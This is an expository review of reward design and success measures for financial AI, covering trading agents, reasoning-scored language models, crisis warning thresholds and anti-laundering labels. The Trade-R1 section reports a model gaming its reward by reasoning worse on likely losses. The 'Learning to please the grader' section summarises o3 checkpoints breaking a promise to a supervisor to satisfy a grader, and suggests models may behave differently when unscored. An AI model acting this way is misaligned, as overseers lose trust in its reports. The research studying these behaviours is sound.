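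An investor that overrates staying soon discovers its mistake because it keeps staying and sees the payoffs. One that underrates staying redeems, collects its safe payoff of 1 and learns nothing about what it missed. It can discover its mistake only when it chooses at random, and the probability of a random choice fell from about 37% after 100,000 rounds to less than 1% at the end of training. In 2001, the organisation scholars Denrell and March named this kind of learning failure the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either.

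The investors also made each other's mistakes worse. When θ is 0.8 and all 29 others redeem, staying pays only 1.05 on average. Staying is still better, but by so little that one default is enough to push a correct estimate of its payoff below 1.

More training did not correct the mistake. At some values of θ, the share of investors who redeemed kept drifting upwards as training continued. It was truly stable for everyone to stay only when θ was exactly 1, where the fund never defaults. The reward had no fault, but the experiment did not meet the conditions under which Q-learning is sure to find the best values: the step size stayed at 0.1, exploration faded away, and every investor faced 29 others who were still learning.

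The investors did not benefit from their mistake. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary for the ECB's research bulletin, Anand and colleagues contrast this "lose-lose" result with studies in which algorithms learn to collude and profit from it.

### Why identical language models disagreed

Instructing the language models to maximise their return did not settle what they should do. At a θ of 0.55, staying is better if no more than 13 of the others redeem. The models worked out this break-even number almost perfectly, averaging 13.6 against a true value of 13.3. But they also needed to guess how many others would redeem, which neither the formula nor the objective specified.

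Some copies of the model assumed that everyone would settle on the outcome that was best for the group, so they stayed. Others redeemed because they expected the rest to play safe, thought each of the others was equally likely to stay or redeem, or wanted to avoid the worst case. All had the same prompt, and Anand and colleagues had set the model's randomness to zero, but tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to change its reasoning. A second language model classified the copies' written reasoning, so the classification is only as reliable as that model's reading.

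In another version of the game, without default risk, each investor saw only a private reading of θ with a small random error. In theory, this leaves only one equilibrium, in which everyone redeems if their own reading is below a cutoff of about 0.57. At a true θ of 0.55, with errors of up to 0.05, all 30 language models reasoned in terms of a cutoff. Fourteen stayed and 16 redeemed, this time because they had received different readings rather than because they had different theories about each other.

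The working paper reports that the Q-learners' behavior depended on the size of the errors in their private signals, although the research bulletin describes them as "unresponsive" to those signals. When the errors were at most 0.01, the Q-learners behaved much as theory predicts. When the errors were up to 0.05, too many redeemed. Investors with low readings left the fund, which reduced the payoff to those who stayed and taught them to leave as well. Unlike default risk, the signals led to stable partial redemptions at intermediate values of θ.

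The experiment does not cleanly separate learning from reasoning, because the language models received the payoff formula while the Q-learners had to discover its consequences by trial and error. Investors in a real fund have no such formula. A language model that had to estimate the risk of default from a few bad experiences might also become too cautious.

### A reward with a known best strategy

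The cause of a poor result is easier to trace when the best strategy is known, so *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (Wong and Campajola, 2026) uses a trading game that mathematicians had already solved.

In the game, a broker serves one client who has private information about where the price is heading and others who place orders at random. The broker takes the other side of their orders and decides at each moment how fast to buy or sell shares in the open market. Trading fast is expensive, while trading slowly leaves the broker exposed to price changes. The broker's payoff is its final cash plus the value of its shares, minus a penalty that grows with the square of the number of shares left over. The best trading speed is a weighted sum of five quantities, including the broker's current holding and the flow of random orders, and the weights are known for every moment of the session.

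Wong and Campajola replaced the broker with an agent trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method. PPO trains two neural networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward is still to come. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, training makes the actor more likely to repeat it, but PPO limits how much the actor's policy can change in one update.

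The original payoff covers a whole session, so Wong and Campajola had to derive a reward for each of its 5,000 steps. They showed that, on average, these rewards add up to the original payoff plus a constant, and they checked the formula numerically. They also showed that dividing the session into steps made almost no difference to the best strategy.

Without the random orders, PPO came fairly close to the known solution. Its trading speed was typically off by about 5.5 on a scale from −100 to 100, but adding the random orders raised the typical error to about 20. The known solution earned an average of 0.13, compared with −7.06 for the PPO agent and −39.19 for a second PPO agent whose network had a memory of earlier steps.

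The problem is unlikely to be that the network was too simple to represent the best strategy. Wong and Campajola tested this with supervised learning, giving the network the correct speed as a label in each situation. The network learned to copy the solution closely and stayed close to it when it controlled the broker. They ran this test only without random orders, but the solution to the harder game just adds one more term to the weighted sum.

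The critic is a more likely cause. In 120 situations, Wong and Campajola compared two trading speeds, one slightly above the agent's choice and one slightly below, and used simulations to estimate which was better. The critic agreed with the simulations 51.7% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. It could still distinguish situations where the broker was likely to do well from those where it was not. Because one step is a small part of a session, changing its speed hardly affects the total, and luck in the remaining steps can easily hide the difference.

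They also tried to make the reward more informative. They used the known solution to rewrite it so that the average reward at each step depended only on how far the agent's speed was from the best speed. This technique, called reward shaping, leaves the ranking of strategies unchanged. The payoff rose by an average of 1.57, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14, so the improvement could be due to chance. The new reward was also noisier, with a standard deviation about 75% higher at each step.

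Multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't change which strategy is best either, yet it reduced the agent's payoff from −5.75 to −34.99. The payoff fell in all five training runs. The size of the rewards affects how PPO adjusts its networks, so two rewards that express the same objective can produce agents that perform very differently.

The agent also had enough information to do well. In one version, Wong and Campajola hid the informed client's holdings and private signal. A controller that used the equations of the game to estimate them from past orders earned 0.1297, almost as much as the solution with full information, while the PPO agent earned −21.68.

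These results do not rule out solving the game with reinforcement learning. Four million training steps amount to only 800 sessions, and more training or a different algorithm might do better. But performance could get worse late in training, so each PPO agent was already the best of several versions saved during training.

Starting from the known solution kept PPO on course. Wong and Campajola froze that strategy and let PPO learn a correction to add to it. They then halved the cost of trading, so that the frozen strategy was no longer the best. The frozen strategy alone earned 0.296, and the correction raised this to 0.302. The best possible strategy would have earned 0.530, so PPO closed 2.22% of the gap. This small improvement appeared in all five runs. The correction brought no reliable improvement when the cost stayed the same or rose by half. Almost all the performance came from the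 mathematical solution, which a developer would not have for most real markets.

### When luck decides the reward

Randomness is an even bigger problem when a language model learns from share returns. Suppose sound analysis adds 0.5 percentage points to a portfolio's average ten-day return, and ten-day returns have a standard deviation of 5%. If the returns are independent and follow a bell curve, the portfolio with the sound analysis will beat one without it only about 53% of the time, so nearly half of such comparisons will reward the worse analysis.

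In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model from Alibaba. They trained it to choose Chinese shares from a daily briefing of news and market data and to explain its choices. For each briefing, the model wrote eight answers, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The basic reward, r, was the portfolio's return over the next ten days, net of trading costs, minus the return of the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies.

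This reward is the same for a lucky guess and a good argument, and it gives the model no incentive to keep its explanations true. Sun and colleagues therefore added a reasoning score, s, between 0 and 1. A second language model judges whether the evidence supports the explanation, whether the decision follows from the explanation, and whether the decision fits the evidence. The score is the average of the three results.

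The briefings were about 30,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), which made judging slow and unreliable, so a search program first picked out the passages about the chosen shares. When the judge read the whole briefing instead, the trained model's return in the Chinese test fell from 37.8% to 26.5%, and its average reasoning score fell from 0.97 to 0.81.

Multiplying the two numbers, the obvious way to combine them, increases the reward for good reasoning when there is a profit but lowers it when there is a loss. If r is −4%, an answer with a reasoning score of 0.9 gets −0.036 and one with a score of 0.2 gets −0.008. The worse argument receives the higher reward, so training makes it more likely.

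Sun and colleagues' solution was an asymmetric reward:

r × (0.5 + s) if r is positive

r × (2 − s) if r is zero or negative

Good reasoning now increases the reward for a gain and softens the penalty for a loss.

| Return and reasoning score | r × s | Asymmetric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 4%, s = 0.9 | 0.036 | 0.056 |
| Gain of 4%, s = 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.028 |
| Loss of 4%, s = 0.9 | −0.036 | −0.044 |
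| Loss of 4%, s = 0.2 | −0.008 | −0.072 |

The model did learn to exploit the simple product reward. Its average reasoning score was 0.711 on profitable choices and 0.578 on losing ones. It could not identify losing choices in advance, but it may have learned to recognise conditions in which its choices often lost money, and to reason badly in them. With the asymmetric reward, the average score on losing choices was 0.966.

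However, once the model's reasoning score is above 0.75, the asymmetric reward also lets it increase its average reward by choosing more volatile shares. At a score of 0.97, for example, gains are multiplied by 1.47 and losses by only 1.03. A portfolio that is equally likely to gain or lose 5% has an average reward of 0.011, even though its average return is zero. If it is equally likely to gain or lose 10%, the average reward is twice as large. In the Chinese test, the model trained with this reward had a largest drawdown of 12.0%, against 9.8% for the untrained model. But a model trained with another reward, r + 2s, which doesn't create this incentive, had a drawdown almost as large, so the incentive can't be the whole explanation.

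The r + 2s reward adds a bonus for good reasoning, regardless of the return. Sun and colleagues chose the weight of 2 to balance the two parts. If r is in percentage points, raising the reasoning score s from 0.5 to 1 adds as much to the reward as one extra percentage point of return.

### What the model learned in China and America

Sun and colleagues trained the model on Chinese data from July 2024 to June 2025. They tested it on the following four months, first in China and then in the United States, where it had not been trained. The tables show averages over five runs. The hallucination rate measures how much the model made up.

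| China | Return | Sharpe ratio | Reasoning score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI 300 index | 17.9% | 3.31 | – | – |
| Untrained model | 32.6% | 2.79 | 0.897 | 1.9% |
| Trained on r alone | 37.6% | 3.03 | 0.437 | 22.5% |
| Trained on r + 2s | 39.4% | 3.07 | 0.956 | 0.4% |
| Trained on the asymmetric reward | 37.8% | 3.04 | 0.974 | 0.1% |

| United States | Return | Sharpe ratio | Reasoning score | Hallucination rate |
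|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | 10.4% | 2.42 | – | – |
| Untrained model | 16.9% | 2.18 | 0.774 | 6.9% |
| Trained on r alone | 12.6% | 1.71 | 0.659 | 14.1% |
| Trained on r + 2s | 11.4% | 1.47 | 0.758 | 9.2% |
| Trained on the asymmetric reward | 15.3% | 1.95 | 0.777 | 8.0% |

In China, the choice of reward made little difference to returns, and the gaps between the three trained versions were about as large as the variation between runs. But it greatly affected the explanations. Training on returns alone halved the reasoning score and raised the hallucination rate from 1.9% to 22.5%. An investor who looked only at returns would not have noticed this, and anyone who used the explanations to decide whether to trust a recommendation would have been badly misled.

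The results were less encouraging in the United States, where the untrained model earned 16.9%, more than any of the three trained versions. The model trained with the asymmetric reward earned the most of the three, but its returns varied so much between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points, that its lead over the other two may be chance. Its reasoning score was practically the same as the untrained model's, and its hallucination rate was slightly higher. Whatever it had learned about sound reasoning from Chinese briefings did not carry over to American ones.

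In China, the CSI 300 had a higher Sharpe ratio than every model that Sun and colleagues tested, including much larger ones from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The models earned higher returns than the index, but they took so much more risk that their risk-adjusted returns were lower. Both markets were also rising strongly during the test, so it provides little evidence of how the models would perform in a bad year.

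The reasoning scores also call for some caution, because two of the rewards directly trained the model to raise them. A higher score may reflect better reasoning or a style that the judge scores highly. Sun and colleagues stopped training before the model had finished improving, and leave open whether longer training would teach it to raise the judge's scores without reasoning better, which they call "verifier hacking".

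### Rewarding form, evidence and decisions

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a different mixture of rewards for *Trading-R1*, an earlier system with a similar name and a model half the size. They trained the model in three stages, rewarding it first for organising its analysis like a professional investment report, then for supporting each opinion with a quotation and a source, and finally for choosing the right one of five recommendations, from "strong sell" to "strong buy". Before each stage of reinforcement learning, the model imitated written examples.

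Xiao and colleagues also made the market signal less noisy. Instead of using a single return, they calculated returns over 3, 7 and 15 days, divided each by the share's recent volatility and took a weighted average. The top 15% of results became "strong buy" and the bottom 3% "strong sell". A freak price move on one day therefore has less influence on the label, although a lucky week can still produce the wrong one. The labels favour buying, with 47% in the two "buy" categories and 15% in the two "sell" categories. Xiao and colleagues defend this by arguing that large, successful companies tend to rise in value, but they acknowledge that it biases the model towards buying.

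On five of the six assets tested, the full system, trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning, had a higher Sharpe ratio than versions trained by only one of these methods. For Apple, the ratios were 1.80 for the full system, −1.27 for imitation alone and 1.14 for reinforcement learning alone. For the sixth asset, Nvidia, the paper gives two different ratios for the full system, 2.72 and 1.88, compared with 2.72 for imitation alone.

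This evidence is weaker than it looks because the model was trained on news and prices from after the test period. The test covered June to August 2024, and the training data ran from January 2024 to May 2025, excluding those three months. The model could have learned from the later data which companies were about to do well. Even with this possible advantage, it had a lower Sharpe ratio on three of the six assets than Qwen3-32B, a larger model with no special training in trading.

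Xiao and colleagues report that their mixed reward could make training unstable, and that too much reinforcement learning made the model's reports less orderly. Their system checks for quotations with sources, but a quotation can be genuine and still be irrelevant to the recommendation. The judge in Trade-R1 checks whether the two are connected, which is a more demanding test but makes the reward depend on another model's judgment.

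### Learning to please the grader

There is evidence from outside finance that reinforcement learning can make a model more inclined to satisfy whatever scores it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The study, conducted jointly by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used tests involving programming tasks and honesty.

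The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. Both copies were then given a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. Honesty depended much more on what the copies had been taught about the grader in a late version than in an earlier one. In the late version, the copy taught that the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy taught that it rewarded honesty. In the earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

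A better grader might not solve this problem. Højmark and colleagues argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) that even a model trained with a perfect grader could behave differently where it is not being graded. Nobody has yet run the same experiment on the trading models described here, but a system like Trade-R1 could face this risk. If a model writes careful explanations only because a judge scores them, it may stop once it believes they are no longer being scored.

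## How is success defined for a supervisor's warning model?

Bank supervisors and central banks use warning models to decide which banks or countries to examine more closely. A model estimates the probability of future trouble from figures such as a bank's capital and its country's house prices. Before training a model, developers must decide which past events count as trouble and how early a warning has to come. They then need a rule for turning the probability into a yes-or-no signal, and the right rule depends on how much worse it is to miss a crisis than to raise a false alarm.

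### From bank records to probabilities

Betz, Oprică and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Distress in European Banks*, modelled 546 banks, each with at least €1 billion in assets, using quarterly data from 2000 to 2011. They labelled a quarter 1 if the bank entered distress within the next eight quarters, and 0 otherwise. They generally dropped the quarters in which a bank was in distress and the four that followed, because data from a bank in the middle of a rescue is of little use for learning how a healthy bank becomes distressed.

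The model is a logistic regression, or logit. It multiplies each indicator by a weight, adds the results to get a score z, and converts the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of −3 gives about 5%. Training chooses the weights that make the recorded labels most probable, which is the same as minimising the logarithmic loss.

The horizon determines which warnings count as correct. With an eight-quarter horizon, a warning nine quarters before a rescue is a false alarm, while one in the last quarter counts as much as one two years ahead. Some uses need earlier warnings. Alessi and Detken, in *Identifying excessive credit growth and leverage*, wanted to warn of national banking crises early enough for the authorities to raise capital requirements, which banks usually get at least a year to meet. They therefore counted warnings in the four years before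 a crisis as correct, but excluded the last three quarters from the analysis.

### What counts as distress?

European banks rarely fail outright, because governments usually step in first. Betz and colleagues found only 13 quarters of bankruptcy, liquidation or default in almost 27,000 bank-quarters. That was far too few to train a model, so they added two other kinds of event, which sometimes overlap.

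| Type of distress | Quarters in distress | Quarters in the two years before |
|---|---|---|
| Direct failure | 13 | 110 |
| State intervention | 153 | 892 |
| Merger in distress | 35 | 228 |
| Any of these | 194 | 1,000 |

State intervention means a government injected capital into the bank or protected it against losses on its assets. It doesn't include emergency loans or guarantees of the bank's debts, so a bank that survived only on emergency loans counts as sound unless it met another part of the definition. A merger counts as distress if the parent received state aid within a year afterwards, or if the bank's bad loans exceeded its capital and loss reserves in the year before. Betz and colleagues applied this last test only to banks that merged, since others in the same condition sometimes survive without help. As a result, two banks with identical accounts can have different labels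 if only one of them merged.

About nine in ten of the quarters labelled 1 came before a state intervention, so the model mainly learned to recognise banks that governments would go on to rescue. Larger banks had a higher estimated probability of distress, which Betz and colleagues take to mean that they are more vulnerable. But governments may also be more willing to rescue a large bank than a small one, and the labels don't distinguish between the two explanations.

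The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, adapted its definition to one policy tool, the countercyclical capital buffer. This buffer is extra capital that banks build up while credit is growing fast and can draw on when losses arrive. *Operationalising the countercyclical capital buffer* (Detken, Weeken and colleagues, 2014) describes how experts edited an existing list of banking crises for this purpose. They removed crises that were not systemic or had nothing to do with a domestic credit boom, and added "would-be" crises, periods in which a boom could well have ended in a crisis if policy action or an outside event had not dampened it. For Germany, they deleted the 1974 failure of the Herstatt bank and added the years 2000 to 2003, when no systemic crisis occurred.

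Adding crises that never happened corrects for those that officials prevented by heeding a warning. Without the correction, the record shows these cases as false alarms, and a model trained on it learns that the warning signs were harmless. The correction relies on experts' opinions about what would have happened if officials had not acted, so the label is partly a human judgement.

The edited list contained 33 crises in 28 countries over 43 years, and 14 of the crises were part of the global financial crisis. For eight of the 33, the indicators did not go back far enough to be useful. A model that does well on such data may mostly have learned the conditions that preceded the 2008 crisis.

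### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a missed crisis costs μ and a false alarm costs 1 − μ, where μ is between 0 and 1, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of a crisis is p, the expected costs are

signal: (1 − p)(1 − μ)

no signal: pμ

Signalling is cheaper when pμ is greater than (1 − p)(1 − μ), which simplifies to

p > 1 − μ

At μ = 0.8, a missed crisis counts four times as much as a false alarm, and the model should signal when the probability of a crisis exceeds 20%. At μ = 0.95, it counts 19 times as much, and the threshold is 5%. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2021), in *Optimizing Policymakers' Loss Functions in Crisis Prediction*, prove that thresholds set this way are best in the long run whatever process generates the crises, as long as the model's probabilities are accurate.

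The assumption that a correct signal carries no loss is optimistic, since preventive action is expensive and may not work. Suppose μ is 0.8 and acting on any signal carries a loss of 0.2, whether or not a crisis was coming. If action always prevents the crisis, the threshold for acting rises from 20% to 25%. If it prevents only half the damage, the threshold is 50%. Officials who doubt their tools should therefore wait for stronger evidence than those who trust them, even if both groups are equally worried about a crisis.

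The harm done by a false alarm also depends on what the signal sets off. Betz and colleagues intend it to trigger an internal review of the bank's finances and business. If the review finds nothing wrong, the authority has lost some staff time but none of its credibility, so a high μ makes sense. A public warning could frighten depositors and damage the authority's reputation. Sarlin and von Schweinitz include μ = 0.2 in their tests to represent such a case, which puts the threshold at 80%. The same model may therefore need one threshold for starting a review and another for making an announcement. It is also unclear whose losses μ should reflect, since an official may fear blame for a missed crisis more or less than the public fears the crisis itself. Betz and colleagues mention this conflict but don't analyze it.

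### Scores that favour silence

Even if a supervisor weighs missed crises against false alarms sensibly, a poor measure of success can lead to a bad warning threshold. Many early studies chose the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio, which is the share of calm periods with a false alarm divided by the share of pre-crisis periods with a correct warning. In data with 1,000 calm quarters and 100 pre-crisis quarters, each quarter with a false alarm adds 0.1 percentage points to the first share, while each quarter with a correct warning adds 1 percentage point to the second.

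| Threshold | Correct signals | False alarms | Noise-to-signal ratio | Total cost at μ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 of 100 | 1 of 1,000 | 0.01 | 72.2 |
| Low | 80 of 100 | 50 of 1,000 | 0.06 | 26.0 |

The high threshold scores better on the ratio, even though it misses 90% of the pre-crisis quarters. Detken and colleagues point out that the ratio is often lowest when a model issues very few signals.

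*On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems* (Sarlin, 2013) proposed a measure called usefulness, which compares the model with having no model. Without a model, a policymaker can still choose to always signal or never signal, whichever gives the smaller loss. Relative usefulness is the share of that loss that the model avoids. In the example, never signalling gives a loss of 80 and always signalling gives a loss of 200, so the low threshold, with a loss of 26, has a relative usefulness of (80 − 26) / 80, or about 68%. A perfect model scores 100%, and a model that does worse than the better fixed rule has a negative score.

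By this measure, the main model of Betz and colleagues was of little use to a policymaker who considered the two errors about equally serious. Its relative usefulness was 2% at μ = 0.6, 23% at μ = 0.8 and 37% at μ = 0.9. The measure can also weight each error by the bank's size, which brings a macroprudential aim into a model of individual banks. Missing a bank with €500 billion in assets then counts a hundred times as much as missing one with €5 billion.

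### How many false alarms is a missed crisis worth?

Sarlin's measure started a dispute about how to express the costs. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, had used a simpler loss function:

simple loss = θ × T₁ + (1 − θ) × T₂

T₁ is the share of pre-crisis periods that the model misses, T₂ is the share of calm periods in which it raises a false alarm, and θ is the weight on missed crises. Sarlin multiplies each share by how common that kind of period is:

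Sarlin's loss = μ × P₁ × T₁ + (1 − μ) × P₂ × T₂

P₁ is the proportion of pre-crisis periods in the data and P₂ the proportion of calm ones. Multiplying the error rates by these proportions converts them back into numbers of errors, so μ weights each individual error, unlike θ, which weights an error rate.

When crises are rare, the simple loss and Sarlin's loss can weigh mistakes very differently. Suppose a country has one crisis year in 43, the frequency that Danielsson and Uthemann cite for a typical developed country, only that year has the label 1, and both weights are 0.5. Under the simple loss, missing the crisis adds 0.5, because it means missing 100% of crises. A false alarm in one of the 42 calm years adds 0.5/42, or about 0.012, so one missed crisis counts as much as 42 false alarms. Under Sarlin's loss, either mistake adds 0.5/43, so a missed crisis counts as much as one false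 alarm.

| Weight on missed crises | Simple loss: false alarms per missed crisis | Simple loss: threshold | Sarlin's loss: false alarms per missed crisis | Sarlin's loss: threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42 | 2.3% | 1 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 168 | 0.6% | 4 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 798 | 0.1% | 19 | 5% |

An official who says that both errors matter equally could therefore end up with a model that signals at a crisis probability of 2.3%, or with one that signals only at 50% and so hardly ever does. The gap is smaller in most real datasets, because developers assign the label 1 to several quarters or years before each crisis. If a fifth of all periods are labelled 1, equal weights in the simple loss make one missed period count as much as four false alarms.

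Each weight can reproduce the other's decisions, since the two losses rank thresholds identically if

θ = μP₁ / (μP₁ + (1 − μ)P₂)

Which number an official should have to state remains in dispute. In their reply, *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, Alessi and Detken (2014) object that Sarlin's approach is not robust to small changes in the preference parameter and is hard to use for policy. The arithmetic supports them when crises are rare. Raising μ from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the weight of a missed crisis from 19 false alarms to 99, and few officials could say which of the two weights is theirs. With one crisis year in 43, the same change moves θ from 0.31 to 0.70, a much easier difference to notice.

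But θ has its own weakness, because its meaning shifts as new data arrive. In one dataset that Sarlin and von Schweinitz used, the proportion of pre-crisis quarters was 19% up to early 2005 and 36% after that. At θ = 0.5, a missed pre-crisis quarter counts as much as 4.3 false alarms in the first period and 1.8 in the second. The simple loss would have given each missed quarter less weight relative to a false alarm just as pre-crisis quarters became more common, even though nobody had changed their view of how bad each error was.

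Sarlin has the better case on what the loss should measure, because officials face the consequences of actual mistakes, not of error rates. Alessi and Detken are right that μ is an awkward number to ask for, but a supervisor could instead state how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed crisis. If it would accept 19, then μ = 0.95.

### Preferences before, within or after estimation

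Even with an agreed μ, developers have to decide where to put it. The usual method is to estimate the probabilities first and then search past data for the threshold with the lowest loss. Sarlin and von Schweinitz compare this with two alternatives. One sets the threshold at 1 − μ before estimation. The other puts the preferences into the training itself, by multiplying the loss on each pre-crisis period by μ and the loss on each calm period by 1 − μ. A true probability p then comes out as

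μp / (μp + (1 − μ)(1 − p))

which exceeds 50% exactly when p exceeds 1 − μ. The threshold in this version is therefore always 50%, but the model's output is no longer a plain probability.

Searching for the best threshold can find patterns in noise. Sarlin and von Schweinitz simulated random crises and unrelated indicators. With 100 observations, which is closer to the size of real crisis datasets, the search still found a threshold with positive usefulness, but this spurious usefulness almost disappeared with 10,000 observations.

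Sarlin and von Schweinitz also rebuilt Lo Duca and Peltonen's 2013 model of systemic crises in 28 countries. The model defines a crisis as a quarter in which an index of market stress is above the country's own 90th percentile, so about a tenth of every country's quarters count as crises, however calm its history. They re-estimated the model each quarter from 2005 to 2009, using only the information available at the time. At μ = 0.8, the threshold found by search varied between 13% and 28%. A country whose probability stayed at 20% could have received a warning in one quarter and none in another.

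The table shows relative usefulness in those years. A score of 1 would be perfect.

| μ | Threshold searched for after estimation | Preferences within estimation | Threshold set before estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.47 | −0.46 | −0.40 |
| 0.5 | −0.12 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| 0.8 | −0.99 | −0.78 | −0.79 |
| 0.95 | −0.81 | −1.08 | −1.11 |

The alternatives did better than the usual method at two of the four values of μ and worse at the other two. At 0.8, which Sarlin and von Schweinitz consider the most realistic value, the model with preferences in its training caught 113 of 164 pre-crisis quarters, against 104 for the usual method, and raised slightly fewer false alarms. For Hong Kong, the usual method warned of the global financial crisis two quarters ahead, and the alternatives warned of it six quarters ahead.

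Every score in the table is negative, so a fixed rule would have beaten all three methods. At μ = 0.8, signalling in every country and every quarter would have had a loss of 0.107, about half that of the usual method. However, this comparison is harsh on the methods because it picks the better fixed rule with hindsight. In the data up to early 2005, never signalling had a slightly lower loss than always signalling. A policymaker who had chosen never to signal on that basis would have had a loss of 0.374, compared with 0.19 to 0.21 for the three methods.

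An earlier version of the study, Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), found larger gains when it estimated the model once and tested it on data up to mid-2007. For μ of 0.7 or more, including preferences in the training raised relative usefulness by 0.1 on average, and setting the threshold beforehand raised it by 0.03. In simulations, though, the alternatives beat the usual method only slightly more than half the time. The better argument for them is stability, because if μ fixes the threshold, a new warning always means that the estimated risk has risen. However, a preset threshold does not protect against biased probabilities, which are likely when crises come in clusters.

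### What machine-learning models optimise

Machine learning has improved estimates of the probability of a financial crisis. *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction* (Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 17 countries from 1870 to 2016, and most of the nonlinear models beat logistic regression on data not used in training. But the formula used to train such a model often doesn't account for how a supervisor weighs missed crises against false alarms.

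Alessi and Detken's model of national crises, for example, is a decision tree, which sorts countries by a series of questions, such as whether debt payments exceed 18% of income. At each step, training picks the question that best separates pre-crisis from calm periods, measured by the Gini index. For a group in which a fraction f of periods are pre-crisis, the index is 2f(1 − f), which is 0 if all periods are alike and 0.5 if they are evenly mixed. This standard formula treats the two kinds of period symmetrically. Preferences come in afterwards, when someone decides what fraction of pre-crisis periods in a group is enough for a warning. Alessi and Detken, who both worked at the European Central Bank, set a low threshold because they assumed, without any policymaker having said so, that policymakers' preferences after 2008 "are likely to have become biased against missing crises".

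The tree caught 85% of pre-crisis periods in the data used to build it and raised false alarms in 4% of calm ones. Alessi and Detken then built another tree with only the data available in early 2006. It gave warnings for six of the 11 countries that had a crisis in the next five years, including Ireland, Spain and the United Kingdom, and for two of the ten that did not. Missing data explain some of the failures.

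Recent studies also tend not to specify how missed crises should be weighed against false alarms. *Grouped fixed effects regularization for binary choice models* (2025) fits a logit to 990 data points, 69 of them banking crises, with an algorithm that groups similar countries. It maximises the likelihood of the recorded labels, which is a purely statistical objective. *Systemic Risk Radar* (2025) uses a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to warn of market crashes. The model had a high detection rate but raised many false alarms. The paper describes this as possibly acceptable for early warning, but doesn't state how much harm either kind of error does.

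*ASRI* (2026) presents an index of systemic risk in cryptocurrency markets and suggests two warning thresholds. The lower threshold detected three of four past crises and produced 109 days of false alarms, while the higher one detected two crises and produced seven days of false alarms. The lower threshold is the better choice for a risk manager who considers detecting one more crisis worth 102 more days of false alarms. However, four crises are very weak evidence for how the two thresholds compare.

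Another approach is to cap the number of false alarms and catch as much as possible within that limit. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) does this for rare episodes in individual securities, choosing each threshold on one set of data and testing it on another.

| Allowed false alarms per security per year | Actual false alarms in the test | Episodes caught |
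|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 11.5% |
| 1 | 1.03 | 24.1% |
| 2 | 1.64 | 42.5% |

A supervisor may find such a limit easier to set than μ, because it knows how many cases its staff can review. The limit doesn't determine whether the warnings are worth the work, which the study leaves to the user to judge.

A model can also score well when failure is defined by another model's calculation. *Determining Insolvency Regions in Banks* (2026) offers supervisors a quick formula for judging whether a bank is insolvent, and reports that it misses fewer than 1.5% of cases. The cases are 10,000 invented combinations of conditions, and the correct answers come from the slower mathematical model that the formula approximates. The test shows that the formula matches the slower model, but it would not count a miss if a bank failed for reasons outside that model.

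Researchers who do put the costs into the loss tend to choose the numbers themselves. *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026), a paper on money laundering, sets the cost of a missed case at 10 or 25 times that of a false alarm. The threshold is then about 9% or 4%, provided that the model's probabilities are accurate and its labels correctly identify money laundering.

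## What does a detector learn when its labels are reports and not proven crimes?

Money laundering is handling money or goods from crime, usually to hide their origin. A bank rarely finds out for certain whether a customer has done this. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of detection methods, points out that laundering has no direct victims, so it can go undetected for longer than card fraud. Courts convict some launderers, but *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026) explains that confirmed cases are too rare to train a model on.

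Developers usually train detectors to predict suspicious activity reports (SARs), in which firms tell the authorities about customers they suspect. The label is 1 if the firm filed a report and 0 if it did not. For every 1, someone chose to investigate the customer, and someone then judged the suspicion strong enough to report. The detector learns to predict those decisions, and it may be much worse at predicting crime.

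Some labels are even further removed from proven crime. *Towards Artificial Intelligence Enabled Financial Crime Detection* (2021) describes a project that used the judgement of a bank's own experts, who mark transactions as suspicious before an authority such as AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, identifies actual laundering. The experts could not label 100,000 transactions by hand, so the plan was to label some automatically.

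### Crimes that nobody reported

For any kind of customer,

probability of a report = probability of an investigation × probability of a report if investigated

Suppose a bank's customers include 100,000 shops and 100,000 property companies, and 1% of each group launders money. Investigators pick 20,000 shops and 5,000 property companies at random and report every launderer they find. They report 200 shops and 50 property companies, which is 0.2% of all the shops and 0.05% of all the property companies. A model trained on these labels will treat a shop as four times as risky as a property company, although the two groups are equally risky.

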